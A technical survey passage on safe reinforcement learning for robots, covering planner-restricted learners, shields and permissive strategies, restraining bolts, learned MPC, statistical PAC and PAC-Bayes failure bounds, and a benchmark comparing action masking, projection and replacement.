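In the grid, DARLING's average reward over the first five episodes was about −100, compared with about −2,250 for a learner that could explore everywhere. The door was always closed at the start and gradually opened more often, so the direct route became the best one after episode 200. DARLING switched to it at around episode 400, but the unrestricted learner had not found it by episode 800.

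In a simulated office building, the unrestricted learner could approach more than 20 doors from a corridor and had not completed the first of three phases after 48 hours. In ten runs of about 14 hours each, DARLING found the best route in every phase. A real robot then used DARLING in the same building for ten days. When its task was to find a particular member of staff, it learned after about 40 episodes to usually go straight to his office, which took around two minutes. A robot that only planned took a little less than ten minutes on average, because it always tried the lab first.

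Leonetti and colleagues guarantee that the best policy in the reduced problem can be learned, and they acknowledge that the full problem may have a better one. They don't claim that the policies in the reduced problem are safe. They note that real experience can be dangerous for physical robots, but their filter removes actions because they are unnecessary, not because they are harmful. Other work that combines planners with learners has similar aims. For example, Illanes, Yan and colleagues, in *Symbolic Planning and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, use planning models so that agents need fewer samples.

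### Short routes along a ledge

Suppose a robot carries parcels from a store room to a loading dock. The shortest plan takes 12 steps, so with μ = 1.5 the planner keeps every plan of up to 18 steps. All of these plans cross three cells of an open ledge, and the robot has a 5 per cent chance of falling at each one. A route through the building avoids the ledge, but the planner discards it because it takes 20 steps.

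The learner now has fewer cells to explore, so it learns a good route sooner. But every policy that remains falls with probability

1 − 0.95³ = 0.143,

or about 14 per cent per trip. Over ten trips, the chance of at least one fall is about 79 per cent.

Here the restriction can even make the final policy more dangerous. If the penalty is 1 for each step and 100 for a fall, a trip along the ledge has an average total penalty of about 25, while the indoor route has a penalty of 20. An unrestricted learner would switch to the indoor route, though only after a number of falls, whereas the restricted learner can't switch no matter how often it falls.

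Raising μ to 2 would allow plans of up to 24 steps, including the indoor route. The search space would then contain a safe policy, but the learner would choose it only if it earned the most reward. If the penalty for a fall were 30 instead of 100, the penalty for a trip along the ledge would be about 15, and the learner would keep falling.

A planner can be stricter and keep an action only if every outcome listed in the model still allows the robot to reach the goal. Planning researchers call the result a strong solution. *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space* (Drexler, Fritzsche and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a graph in which the agent chooses the action and the environment determines the outcome. A program computes it by working backwards from the goal, marking a state as solved if some action there leads only to states already marked.

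Stepping onto the ledge can lead to a fall, after which no plan leads to the dock. The planner therefore removes every action that leads onto the ledge, leaving only the indoor route, which has no risk of falling in the model. The model must list slipping as a possible outcome, but it doesn't have to include the 5 per cent probability. If the model omits slipping, the planner keeps the ledge routes too.

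DARLING's planner keeps an action if one favourable outcome leads efficiently to the goal. This restricts the search but does not prove anything about safety. A strong planner keeps an action only if the robot is guaranteed to reach the goal whatever the outcome, but safety does not require that guarantee. If an indoor door may stay stuck forever, no strong solution exists, even though waiting in front of the door is harmless.

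### Strategies that contain only safe choices

*Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints* (Wen, Ehlers and Topcu, 2015) separates the requirement from the reward. It describes the system and its environment as two players in a game, as in the construction of a shield, and expresses the requirement in temporal logic. A program first computes a permissive strategy, which may allow several actions in the same situation. This strategy must satisfy the requirement whichever allowed action the system picks, and it must include every strategy that satisfies the requirement and depends only on the current state. The learner then searches within the permissive strategy for the policy with the best reward. The reward function does not have to be known beforehand.

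A maximally permissive strategy includes every strategy that satisfies the requirement. For a safety property, it allows exactly the actions that keep the system in the winning region, so it can serve as a shield that gives the learner a list of safe actions. If the property is "never fall", the parcel robot's strategy would allow every indoor move, including waiting, and any policy learned within those limits would be safe in the model.

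Wen and colleagues show that, for certain kinds of requirement, the learned policy is both correct and optimal, meaning that it earns the highest reward that can be guaranteed whatever the environment does. For other requirements, the policy is still correct but may not be optimal.

They give an example in which no best policy with finite memory exists. In a version of it, a robot must eventually leave a room. It earns 10 for every step it spends there, including the step on which it leaves, and nothing afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.9, leaving at the tenth step earns about 65 and leaving at the twentieth about 88. Staying one step longer always earns more, but staying for ever breaks the requirement to leave. Safety properties don't cause this difficulty, because any violation of one happens at a definite step.

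When the requirement allows a small probability of failure, choices that are safe separately may be unsafe together once plans are merged, as with the two rooms described earlier. Suppose the parcel robot's route passes two ledges, each one cell long, and the robot can walk around either of them. The chance of a fall must not exceed 6 per cent. A plan that crosses only one ledge has a risk of 5 per cent. But a table that merges one such plan for each ledge, as DARLING would, also allows the robot to cross both, with a risk of 9.75 per cent.

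One could list and exclude every combination of actions that together break the limit, but the list may be enormous. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs*, Junges and colleagues construct a chain of decisions that breaks the limit once half the choices are risky. With 20 decisions, the list would include 184,756 combinations of ten risky choices.

Their constraint solver therefore finds only one safe set of actions at a time, and the learner searches it for the policy with the lowest cost. The solver then excludes that policy and looks for another safe set. This continues until a policy's cost is low enough or known lower bounds on the costs show that no other policy can do better. In their example, a robot has to avoid a janitor who moves at random, and it learns the cost of crossing each type of floor only by driving over it. Each set is safe before the robot enters it,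 so the risk of meeting the janitor never exceeds the limit while the robot explores.

### Restraining bolts

De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2019), in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, also write requirements in temporal logic but enforce them through rewards. The restraining bolt is a separate component with its own sensors. It tracks the learner's progress on each requirement and gives an extra reward when the learner satisfies one. The learner doesn't need access to the bolt's sensor readings, as long as it receives the bolt's rewards and record of progress.

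A bolt's reward changes which policy is best but leaves every policy in the search space. Suppose the parcel robot loses 1 point per step and none for falling, and can take either the indoor route or the ledge, which is about nine steps shorter. If a bolt adds 5 points for each trip that never touches the ledge, the ledge route still scores higher, but a bonus of 50 makes the indoor route best. Even then, the robot may step onto the ledge while exploring, before it has learned to avoid it. A bolt guides the learner towards the requirement, so a hard guarantee would need something else to block violations.

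### Planning at every step with learned settings

The methods so far plan before the learner starts or when something unexpected happens, but model predictive control replans at every step. The controller computes the best sequence of commands for the next N steps, executes only the first, and repeats the calculation from the new state. This calculation serves as the policy itself, whereas a predictive safety filter uses a similar one to correct another policy's command.

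According to *Learning safety in model-based Reinforcement Learning using MPC and Gaussian Processes* (2022), Gros and Zanon proposed in 2020 to let reinforcement learning adjust such a controller. The planning problem contains adjustable numbers θ:

minimise ℓ_θ(x₀, u₀) + … + ℓ_θ(x_{N−1}, u_{N−1}) + V_θ(x_N),

subject to x_{k+1} = f_θ(x_k, u_k) and the safety constraints.

Here x_k is the predicted state, u_k is the planned command, ℓ_θ is the cost of a step, V_θ is the estimated cost after the plan ends and f_θ is the model. Sensitivity analysis shows how the best command changes when θ changes slightly, so the learner can improve θ with standard gradient methods.

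The one-variable machine from the previous section shows which of these numbers it may change. The machine's deviation x follows x′ = 1.2x + u + w and must stay within |x| ≤ 1. The disturbance w is at most 0.1 in either direction. Suppose the motor limits the command u to between −0.25 and 0.25, and the machine earns more when x is higher.

If the constraint doesn't account for the disturbance, the controller steers to x = 1 and the next disturbance takes it to 1.1. A robust constraint allows for the worst disturbance by keeping the planned state within 0.9. The real state can then be as high as 1.0. From there, even the strongest correction gives a planned state of 1.2 − 0.25 = 0.95, which exceeds 0.9. The planning problem then has no solution, so the controller has no safe command to execute.

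The controller therefore also needs continued feasibility, meaning that every permitted command leads to states where another permitted command exists. Here, it must keep |x| ≤ 0.75, so the planned state must stay within 0.65. From 0.75, the strongest correction leads to exactly 0.65, so the controller always has a command available. A longer lookahead can't replace this condition. If the machine starts at 0.76 and corrects as strongly as it can, it stays within the limit for 17 steps even under the worst disturbances, but can exceed it on the 18th.

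With these constraints in place, the learner can give ℓ_θ and V_θ any values. A cost that rewards a deviation of 5 makes the controller stay close to 0.75 without crossing it. The learner could still make the machine oscillate inside the safe range, because a proof that it settles usually depends on the cost.

Letting the learner change the model inside the constraints can make the controller unsafe. Suppose the learner changes the growth factor in that model from 1.2 to 1.1 because this raises the reward. At x = 0.75, a correction of −0.175 now satisfies the constraints. The real machine can then reach 0.825, where the motor is too weak to hold it against the worst disturbances, and it can exceed the limit seven steps later. To avoid this, engineers can let the learner adjust one model for predicting reward and keep a separate, cautious model for the constraints.

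Even a more cautious setting can leave the controller without a valid command if it takes effect at the wrong moment. If the learner raises the assumed disturbance from 0.1 to 0.15, the safe range shrinks to |x| ≤ 0.5. If the machine is at 0.7 at that point, no command meets the new constraint, so the controller should keep the old setting until the deviation has fallen to 0.5.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust MPC* (Zanon and Gros, 2019) combines reinforcement learning with model predictive control under robust constraints. The survey *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists another paper by Zanon and Gros on stability and safety guarantees. *Learning safety in model-based Reinforcement Learning using MPC and Gaussian Processes* states that certificates for such controllers are still difficult to obtain, and that a careless update can produce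 a controller that violates the constraints. Its method uses a Gaussian process to estimate from data which settings are safe, so the estimate also depends on an assumption about how smoothly safety varies with the settings.

### Learned search control

Drexler and colleagues restrict the planner's own search. They consider families of puzzles and logistics tasks in which every action has one certain outcome. For each family, a language model writes rules that limit which actions the search considers. An ordinary rule has to work for every option it allows, but a "choose" rule needs only one option to work, and the search tries them in turn. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes to marked places, and a wrong push can leave a box stuck for good. A choose rule lets the search try one box and return to try another if the first doesn't lead to a solution.

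Software accepts the rules only if it can prove that they always stop running. In Peg Solitaire, for instance, each jump removes a peg, so the jumps must end. Drexler and colleagues prove that this condition also limits the length of every run to a polynomial in the number of objects. The search can then store only its current path instead of every state it has visited, which saves much memory. The search may still take a very long time. With ten choices of ten options each, there are up to 11 billion sequences to try.

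The bound applies to every task in the family, but it doesn't guarantee that the search will find a plan. Drexler and colleagues prove success only for the training tasks. On new tasks, the search solved 1,709 of 1,890, compared with 1,398 for the best existing planner. The new tasks were often far larger, with up to 19,615 objects, while no training task outside two families had more than 65.

The table shows six families from one of the two test collections. The search had 30 minutes for each task.

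| Family | Choose rules | Training tasks with a proof | New tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 0 | 356 | 30 of 30 |
| Grid | 0 | 239 | 16 of 30 |
| Woodworking | 1 | 296 | 30 of 30 |
| Freecell | 9 | 984 | 10 of 30 |
| Nomystery | 2 | 326 | 1 of 30 |
| Sokoban | 50 | 892 | 3 of 30 |

A failure can mean that the rules don't work for the task or that the search ran out of time or memory. Either way, in half of these families, hundreds of proofs on small tasks poorly predicted success on large ones. For some families, no set of rules that passes the termination test can succeed. In the Towers of Hanoi, for example, the shortest solution doubles in length with each added disk, so it eventually exceeds any polynomial bound.

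These failures do no damage, because the search takes place in a model and returns a plan only after reaching the goal there. A robot that tried its options on the real ledge could not return to the previous state after a fall. It could directly follow rules that have no choose points, since these never require it to go back. But the proof would cover only the training tasks, and only a model in which every action has its expected outcome.

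## What a small policy class proves statistically

A small policy class can strengthen a safety claim even without a proof about each policy or a model of the environment. When engineers test many policies and keep the one with the best record, part of that record may be luck. With fewer policies to compare, luck is less likely to explain a good record.

If a policy completes 300 independent trials without a failure, this shows with 95 per cent confidence that it fails less than 1 per cent of the time. Suppose engineers run 300 trials on each of 1,000 policies that all fail exactly 1 per cent of the time. Each policy has a 4.9 per cent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of a perfect record, so about 49 will probably have one. If the engineers pick one of these and claim that it fails less than 1 per cent of the time, they will be wrong.

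### The bound for a finite class

Let |Π| be the number of policies in the class Π, n the number of test scenarios and δ the accepted chance of a false claim. At 99 per cent confidence, δ is 0.01. The bound follows in three steps:

1. A policy with a failure rate above ε passes n independent scenarios with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn).
2. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, a rule called the union bound. The chance that any policy with a failure rate above ε has a perfect record is therefore at most |Π|·e^(−εn).
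3. Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy in Π that passed all n scenarios has a failure rate of at most

ln(|Π|/δ)/n.

The lecture notes *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009) derive this result for programs that classify data, and the same argument works for policies. The engineers can test all the policies on the same scenarios, because the union bound doesn't require the policies' failures to be independent. They can also choose any policy with a perfect record, since the bound covers all the policies at once.

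The table shows the result at 99 per cent confidence.

| Policies compared | Bound on the failure rate after 10,000 scenarios without a failure | Failure-free scenarios needed for a bound of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1, fixed in advance | 0.046% | about 4,600 |
| 1,000 | 0.115% | about 11,500 |
| 1 billion | 0.253% | about 25,300 |

If the chosen policy failed in some scenarios, engineers can use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to be from its expected value. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) combines it with the union bound to show that the true failure rate is at most the observed rate plus √(ln(|Π|/δ)/(2n)). For 1,000 policies and 10,000 scenarios, this adds 2.4 percentage points, about 20 times the bound for a perfect record. The margin is wide because it must also hold for failure rates near 50 per cent, where test results vary most.

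### Fewer policies or more tests

The bound depends on the class size only through its logarithm. Reducing the class from a billion policies to a thousand lowers the bound from 0.253 to 0.115 per cent. Running 22,000 scenarios instead of 10,000 has the same effect without removing any policies.

The water-tank shield reduces the number of possible policies from 2¹⁹⁸ to 2¹⁸⁶. After 10,000 scenarios without a violation, this reduction would lower the bound on the probability of a violation only from 1.42 to 1.34 per cent. It therefore adds almost no statistical evidence of safety, but the shield comes with a proof that none of the remaining policies can make the modelled tank overflow.

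Engineers can also avoid the penalty for a large class by testing the chosen policy on fresh scenarios. That policy then counts as one candidate, even if training searched through billions. Suppose the engineers use 5,000 scenarios to choose from a billion policies and another 5,000 to test their choice. If the policy passes all of the second set, they can be 99 per cent confident that its failure rate is below 0.092 per cent. Using all 10,000 scenarios to compare even 1,000 policies would give a weaker bound. At this confidence level, splitting the scenarios equally gives a tighter bound whenever there are more than 100 candidates.

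Compared with this equal split, a small class can at best halve the bound. But a policy chosen from a small class is also less likely to have done well by luck and to fail on the fresh scenarios than one chosen from a billion candidates. This advantage matters most when scenarios are scarce.

### Distance from a prior

Counting policies gives weak bounds for neural networks. The robot-arm policy in an earlier section had 98 parameters. If each is a 32-bit number, there are 2³¹³⁶ possible policies, and the bound after 10,000 scenarios without a failure is 22 per cent. With the original 747 parameters, it exceeds 100 per cent. Many of these policies are nearly identical and would fail in the same scenarios, but the union bound adds up their chances as if they never failed together. *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial* (2014) calls the union bound crude in such cases and notes that the proof does not work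 for continuous classes.

Giving the policies unequal weights before testing can improve the bound. The weights must add up to at most 1, and the bound then uses 1 divided by the chosen policy's weight in place of |Π|. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) calls this Occam's razor bound. Suppose 1,000 simple controllers split half the weight equally and a billion others split the rest. After 10,000 perfect scenarios, the bound is 0.122 per cent for a simple controller and 0.260 per cent for any other. The bound for a simple controller is only slightly looser than it would be if the class contained just the 1,000 simple ones.

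PAC-Bayes theory extends this idea to continuous classes ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct"). Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, apply it to robots. The designers first choose a prior P₀, a probability distribution over policies. Training on N example environments produces another distribution, P, from which the robot draws its policy at random. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected failure rate in new environments is at most

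(average failure rate in training) + √((KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ))/(2N)).

KL(P‖P₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which CPO also uses to measure the difference between policies. Suppose the prior gives equal weight to 50 policies. If P always picks the same one, the divergence is ln 50, or about 3.9, so it still depends on the size of the class. If P spreads its weight equally over ten of them, the divergence is only about 1.6. The learning algorithm minimises the whole expression, so it may return a P with a slightly worse training record if that P is closer to the prior.

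Majumdar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated wheeled robot that drives at a fixed speed among 20 to 40 randomly placed cylinders. The class contained 50 policies, which differed in how they reacted to nearby obstacles. The table compares the bounds at 99 per cent confidence to the collision rates measured in 100,000 environments. The bounds were computed with a tighter version of the formula.

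| Training environments | Bound on the collision rate | Measured collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| 500 | 13.5% | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |

More training environments tightened the bound but hardly reduced the robot's collisions, which still occurred in about one run in twelve. A larger class with ten continuous parameters, trained on 100 environments, had a lower collision rate of 7.5 per cent but a weaker bound of 22.4 per cent, so in this comparison restricting the class improved the guarantee but did not make the robot safer.

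For a hardware test, they trained a small drone in 1,000 simulated environments, using a class of 100 policies. The bound on its failure rate was 11.4 per cent, and the real drone failed in 2 of 20 flights. This is consistent with the bound but weak evidence for it, since 2 failures in 20 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The theorem covers real flights only if the simulation matches them. The drone had no obstacle sensor, and a computer calculated the readings from motion-capture data, so the flights did not test how the policies handle real sensor errors.

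The bound applies to the average over the random choice of policy. An average failure rate of 1 per cent could mean that one policy in a hundred always fails. *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (Boroujeni, Galimberti and colleagues, 2025) instead bounds the cost of the single controller that the designers draw and install. The prior includes only stabilising controllers, so whichever one they draw is stable in the model.

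Boroujeni and colleagues simulated two robots that had to pass through a narrow gap, using 32 samples of random starting conditions for training. With one type of network, ordinary training led to 4.6 collisions per hundred test runs, while the PAC-Bayes method led to fewer than one. But the theorem bounds an average cost that also includes distance from the target and control effort, so it doesn't directly bound the collision rate. With the original prior, the bound was uninformative for 128 samples or fewer. When the researchers used part of the data to build a better prior and the rest to compute the bound, it was informative with as few as four samples.

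### Independent scenarios from the conditions of use

All these bounds assume that the scenarios are independent samples from the conditions in which the policy will operate. Majumdar and colleagues also tested their simulated robot with obstacles whose average radius was 11 centimetres larger than in training. With 5,000 training environments, the ordinary bound was 7.0 per cent for the original conditions. Among the larger obstacles, even a policy trained to allow for such changes collided in 8.2 per cent of runs. A version of the theorem that covers any change up to a stated size gave a valid but looser bound of 19.7 per cent.

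Herceg and Antunes (2026), in *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, add a penalty L·ρ to the bound on average cost, where ρ is the largest assumed difference between training and use, and L measures how strongly the controller's cost responds to changes in the disturbances. The penalty is larger for more sensitive controllers, so training favours less sensitive ones. The designers still have to choose ρ, and training data alone cannot show how different the conditions of use will be.

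Dependence between tests also weakens the evidence. Suppose engineers generate 10,000 driving scenarios by varying 100 road layouts, and whether a policy fails depends only on the layout. They have only 100 independent tests, and the bound for a single policy rises from 0.046 to 4.6 per cent. Nor are 10,000 seconds of safe driving 10,000 independent tests, because each second depends on the one before. *Gaussian Mixture-Based Inverse Perception Contract for Uncertainty-Aware Robot Navigation* (2026) therefore applies its statistical bound to whole trials. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that even whole trials may be correlated if they share a setup or an operator.

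### Using the same tests again

Engineers often test a policy, study its failures, revise it and run the same tests again. The revised policy depends on the earlier results, so the class must include every policy the engineers could have ended up with.

Suppose the developers learn after each round of testing only which of the 10,000 scenarios the policy failed first, and this alone determines the next revision. After five rounds, the sixth version could be any of 10,000⁵, or 10²⁰, policies. If it passes every scenario, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.51 per cent. Counting only the six versions they built would give 0.064 per cent, which is too low by a factor of eight.

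Testing each version on fresh scenarios solves this problem, but ten versions would need 15,000 scenarios each, or up to 150,000 in total, to achieve the 0.046 per cent bound. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) notes that this approach usually requires a huge number of samples. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) gives an algorithm for checking many successive versions on the same data while provably avoiding overfitting.

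### Rare catastrophes

The earlier fleet of 1,000 warehouse robots completes 10,000 episodes a day, so 10,000 tests equal one day of work. At a failure rate of 0.046 per cent, the fleet would still crash between four and five times a day on average. To show with 99 per cent confidence that it crashes less than once a year on average, engineers would need about 16.8 million independent tests without a crash, even for one policy fixed in advance.

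*Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) acknowledges that it is hard for statistical methods in general to give meaningful guarantees for policies that already succeed 99.9 per cent of the time. For road vehicles, *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) considers a target of 7.1 failures per billion miles. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a vehicle meets this target would take about 844 million failure-free miles, including a safety factor of 2.

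## Effects on learning speed and final performance

Developers often restrict a learner because they expect it to need less training. In published results, restriction reduces training in some tasks, has no effect in others and sometimes lowers reward. The effect depends largely on what the restriction removes and on what the learner records when a shield or filter changes its action.

### Longer episodes and fewer dead ends

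Suppose a robot's only reward is at a target 20 steps away, and at each step an untrained learner has a 10 per cent chance of making an error that ends the episode. Then 12 per cent of episodes (0.9²⁰) last long enough to reach the target. If a shield prevents these errors, every episode lasts long enough, so the learner has about eight times as many chances to find the reward in the same number of episodes.

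However, the failed episodes are short. Without the shield, an episode lasts 8.8 steps on average, so the advantage per step of experience is only 3.6 times. A shield therefore looks more effective on a learning curve that counts episodes than on one that counts steps.

*Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) also gives longer episodes as one reason shields help when rewards are rare. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) describes another reason, using an environment with three regions. Region A contains neither danger nor a goal, region B always leads to the goal, and region C carries a small risk of failure. A learner that chooses at random enters each region in a third of the episodes. If the path to a reward is shorter in C than in B, the learner may at first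 prefer C. A shield that blocks A and C gives the learner three times as many episodes in B to learn from.

A shield that enforced only safety would block C but leave A open, because nothing bad happens there. The shields of Carr and colleagues also require that the goal remain reachable, so part of their effect on learning speed comes from a requirement unrelated to avoiding harm. Even these shields cannot make the learner go to the goal. The theorem guarantees that the learner will eventually reach the goal if it keeps trying every permitted action, but gives no limit on the number of steps.

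In the experiments, agents could not observe the whole state and received few rewards. Shields sped up learning and could also improve final performance. Some agents had no shield, only a state estimator, a program that tracks which states the system might be in. The estimator can save an agent from remembering an early signal that determines the right action much later. It sped up learning less than the shield did, and these agents still made unsafe choices.

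### Invalid moves and unsafe moves

In many games, most of the actions a program can output are invalid at any given moment. If a game has 1,000 possible actions and only 10 are valid, a learner that picks at random makes a valid choice once in every hundred attempts on average. Masking the invalid actions makes every attempt valid.

The mask sets the probability of each invalid move to zero and scales up the rest so that they sum to one. If a policy gives three moves the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first is invalid, the other two get 0.6 and 0.4. Krasowski and colleagues use the same formula for safety masks and credit it to Huang and Ontañón (2022), who studied how invalid-action masking affects policy-gradient algorithms. These algorithms adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that should raise expected reward.

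An invalid-move mask comes from the rules of the game, so developers don't need to model how the world responds. It removes nothing of value if invalid moves have no effect, and if it lets one through, the learner loses only a little time. A safety mask uses the same code, but it may remove actions that earn a high reward, and an error in it can cause an accident. Krasowski and colleagues point out that Huang and Ontañón assume the full set of allowed actions is known, which is usually true only in games and grid worlds.

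The learning algorithm has to apply either type of mask to its updates as well as to its choices. Q-learning, for example, estimates an action's value from the reward and the value of the best next action. Suppose the best permitted next action is worth 4, and a blocked action has an initial estimate of 10 that never changes because the learner can't try it. With no immediate reward and a discount factor of 0.9, the correct update is towards 3.6. If the algorithm includes the blocked action, it updates towards 9 and learns to seek out a state that is worth much less than estimated.

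### When corrections hide differences

Masking limits the available actions before the learner chooses, while a safety filter usually corrects the command afterwards. Suppose a motor accepts commands between −1 and 1, and the filter reduces anything above 0.7 to 0.7. The reward is −(u − 0.5)², where u is the executed command, so the best command is 0.5.

| Proposed command | Executed command | Reward | Reward with a fixed penalty of 0.1 | Reward minus the size of the correction |
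|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.04 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.04 | −0.14 | −0.24 |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | −0.04 | −0.14 | −0.34 |

The three proposals above the limit lead to the same command and the same reward. A learner that tries only these gets no indication that it should lower its proposals. If its proposals vary around 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1, only 2.3 per cent of them fall below 0.7, so it learns slowly. A fixed penalty doesn't distinguish the three proposals either, but it makes the difference in reward between them and 0.6 much larger. If the penalty grows with the size of the correction, the learner can tell from these three alone that it should lower its proposals.

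An algorithm that ignores the correction can also move in the wrong direction. Suppose the reward would be highest at a command of 0.9, but the filter executes 0.7. The reward rises with the command at 0.7, so if the algorithm applies this slope to its own proposal, it keeps raising the proposal even though the filter executes 0.7 every time. If 0.5 later becomes the best command, the proposal has to fall back below 0.7 before the machine behaves differently.

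According to Krasowski and colleagues, Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) found that Q-learning needs no change when a filter projects its actions onto the safe set. If the safe limit is 0.7, for example, Q-learning can learn that all proposals above 0.7 have the same value and compare that value with the value of proposing 0.6. For policy-gradient methods, Gros and colleagues argue that stable learning requires including the projection in the gradient.

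When a policy outputs several commands, a projection layer inside the network, like the one by Donti and colleagues, preserves the useful part of the gradient during training. If the filter changes the pair (0.9, 0.3) to (0.7, 0.3), a small change to the first command has no effect on the result, but a change to the second does. The layer doesn't solve the problem in the table, because the first command still gets no gradient.

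Krasowski and colleagues propose a form of masking for continuous commands that avoids the flat region by shrinking the whole range of commands to fit the safe range. If the safe range is −0.7 to 0.7, the proposals 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 become 0.56, 0.63 and 0.70, which the learner can tell apart. The method requires the safe range to have the same centre as the full range. If the safe commands run from −1 to 0.7, it can use only −0.7 to 0.7, which excludes the safe commands below −0.7.

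Restrictions can also reduce performance in ways that don't depend on the gradient. An unprotected learner may learn more about the environment by trying unsafe actions, as Krasowski and colleagues acknowledge. A limit can also be too strict. If commands up to 0.9 are safe and the best one is 0.85, a filter that stops at 0.7 lowers the final reward however long training lasts.

### A benchmark of masking, replacement and projection

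Krasowski and colleagues measured these effects in two simulated tasks. In one, a motor has to keep a pendulum upright. In the other, a quadrotor that moves only in a vertical plane has to hover at a fixed point despite random disturbances. The quadrotor has six state variables and two commands.

One study compared masking with projection and with two kinds of replacement, one that executes a random safe action and one that executes a backup policy's action. All methods used the same control-invariant set, so the differences in performance come from the correction method, not from a better safety proof.

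They combined these methods with five learning algorithms. DQN is a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network and chooses from a fixed list of actions. TD3 and SAC produce continuous commands and learn from stored past experience. PPO learns only from recent experience, and they ran one version with continuous commands and one with a list of actions. They trained each combination ten times, for 60,000 steps on the pendulum and 200,000 on the quadrotor.

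No protected learner violated the safety requirement, as the proof predicts. The unprotected learners violated it in both tasks during training, even after their rewards had stopped improving. The protected learners earned more reward at the start of training and converged about as fast as the unprotected ones or faster. On average across the five algorithms, learners whose unsafe actions were replaced with random safe ones earned more reward than those that used masking or projection.

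The table shows results from 30 test episodes with the quadrotor after training. Rewards are negative, so values closer to zero are better. The percentage is the share of steps in which the filter changed the action or, in the first row, the violation rate. "Proposal" means the learner recorded the action it had proposed together with the reward that followed. Masking has no comparable percentage because it changes which actions are available instead of correcting the chosen action.

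| Method | What the learner recorded | TD3 | PPO, continuous | PPO, list of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | Proposal | −0.90; 95% | −0.86; 94% | −0.11; 0% |
| Masking | Proposal | −0.16 | −0.43 | −0.25 |
| Projection | Proposal | −0.25; 26% | −0.31; 47% | −0.34; 46% |
| Projection | Proposal with penalty | −0.22; 26% | −0.33; 44% | −0.24; 2% |
| Random safe action | Proposal | −0.19; 12% | −0.39; 23% | −0.13; 2% |
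| Random safe action | Proposal with penalty | −0.21; 13% | −0.28; 10% | −0.11; 0% |
| Random safe action | Executed action | −0.18; 7% | −0.43; 86% | −0.42; 82% |
| Backup action | Proposal | −0.26; 5% | −0.27; 27% | −0.34; 41% |
| Backup action | Proposal with penalty | −0.20; 5% | −0.31; 8% | −0.19; 1% |

Protection helped most when the unprotected learner had failed. TD3 and continuous PPO violated the requirement almost all the time without protection, and every form of protection greatly improved their reward. PPO with a list of actions learned to hover well without protection, and no protected version earned more reward. The unprotected version's violation rate rounds to zero, but 30 episodes are too few to rule out a failure rate of several per cent.

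One of the paper's main results is that replacement and projection with a penalty outperformed the average unprotected learner during training. But that average is easy to beat if some unprotected learners did as badly in training as they did in these tests.

Projection needed many more corrections than replacement. With SAC, it changed 52 per cent of actions and earned a reward of −0.20, while replacement with random safe actions changed 5 per cent and earned −0.15. Krasowski and colleagues explain that projection usually picks an action on the edge of the safe set. This often leaves few safe actions at the next step, so after several unsafe proposals in a row, the learner may have almost no choice. Small numerical errors also sometimes made the projection problem unsolvable. Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless a barrier function or predictive controller is already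 available.

Masking was the best method in the table for TD3 and tied for the worst for continuous PPO. The pendulum results don't help much in ranking the methods, because most combinations earned nearly the same reward.

### Penalties and recorded actions

PPO is designed to learn from actions chosen by its own current policy. Recording the executed action therefore conflicts with its design, even though that record seems more accurate because the reward belongs to the executed action. When the random replacements were recorded instead of PPO's proposals, the filter still had to change more than 80 per cent of PPO's actions after training. TD3 can learn from actions that another policy chose, and it performed slightly better with the executed actions than with its own proposals.

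For projection, Krasowski and colleagues report that recording the executed action helped on average across the five algorithms. But in the final tests, both versions of PPO scored −0.44 with it, worse than with any other choice of what to record. They recommend it only for algorithms that, like TD3, can learn from other policies' data.

They prefer penalizing each corrected action, even with a simple constant penalty. The penalty raised the reward in six of the nine comparisons possible from the table. It reduced the number of corrections in all six comparisons that used PPO but hardly changed it in those that used TD3.

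A penalty can also make the learner too cautious. Suppose the reward equals the executed command, the limit is 0.7 and each correction carries a penalty of 1. The best safe command is 0.7. But if the learner's proposals vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, aiming at 0.7 would trigger the penalty half the time. The best average proposal is about 0.53, so the robot gives up about a quarter of the possible reward. The loss shrinks if the learner reduces the variation later in training.

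Krasowski and colleagues warn that other tasks may need more careful tuning, and that a penalty could fail altogether if the learner finds an unintended way to earn reward. They also say it is unclear whether policy-gradient methods need a corrected gradient in practice or only a penalty.

### Learning curves with and without a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues compared learning curves in several tasks. In one, a robot in a 9 × 9 grid had to visit coloured regions in a given order without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two steps. Over 100 episodes, a robot with a shield learned faster than one without. A large penalty for violations was a poor substitute for a shield in this task, because the unshielded robot trained with it never reached the maximum reward.

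Having fewer actions to choose from may not explain the whole difference. The shielded learner proposed three actions in order of preference. If the shield rejected all three, the learner updated its estimates for each of them and for the action the shield executed, so it could make four updates from a single step, while an ordinary learner makes one.

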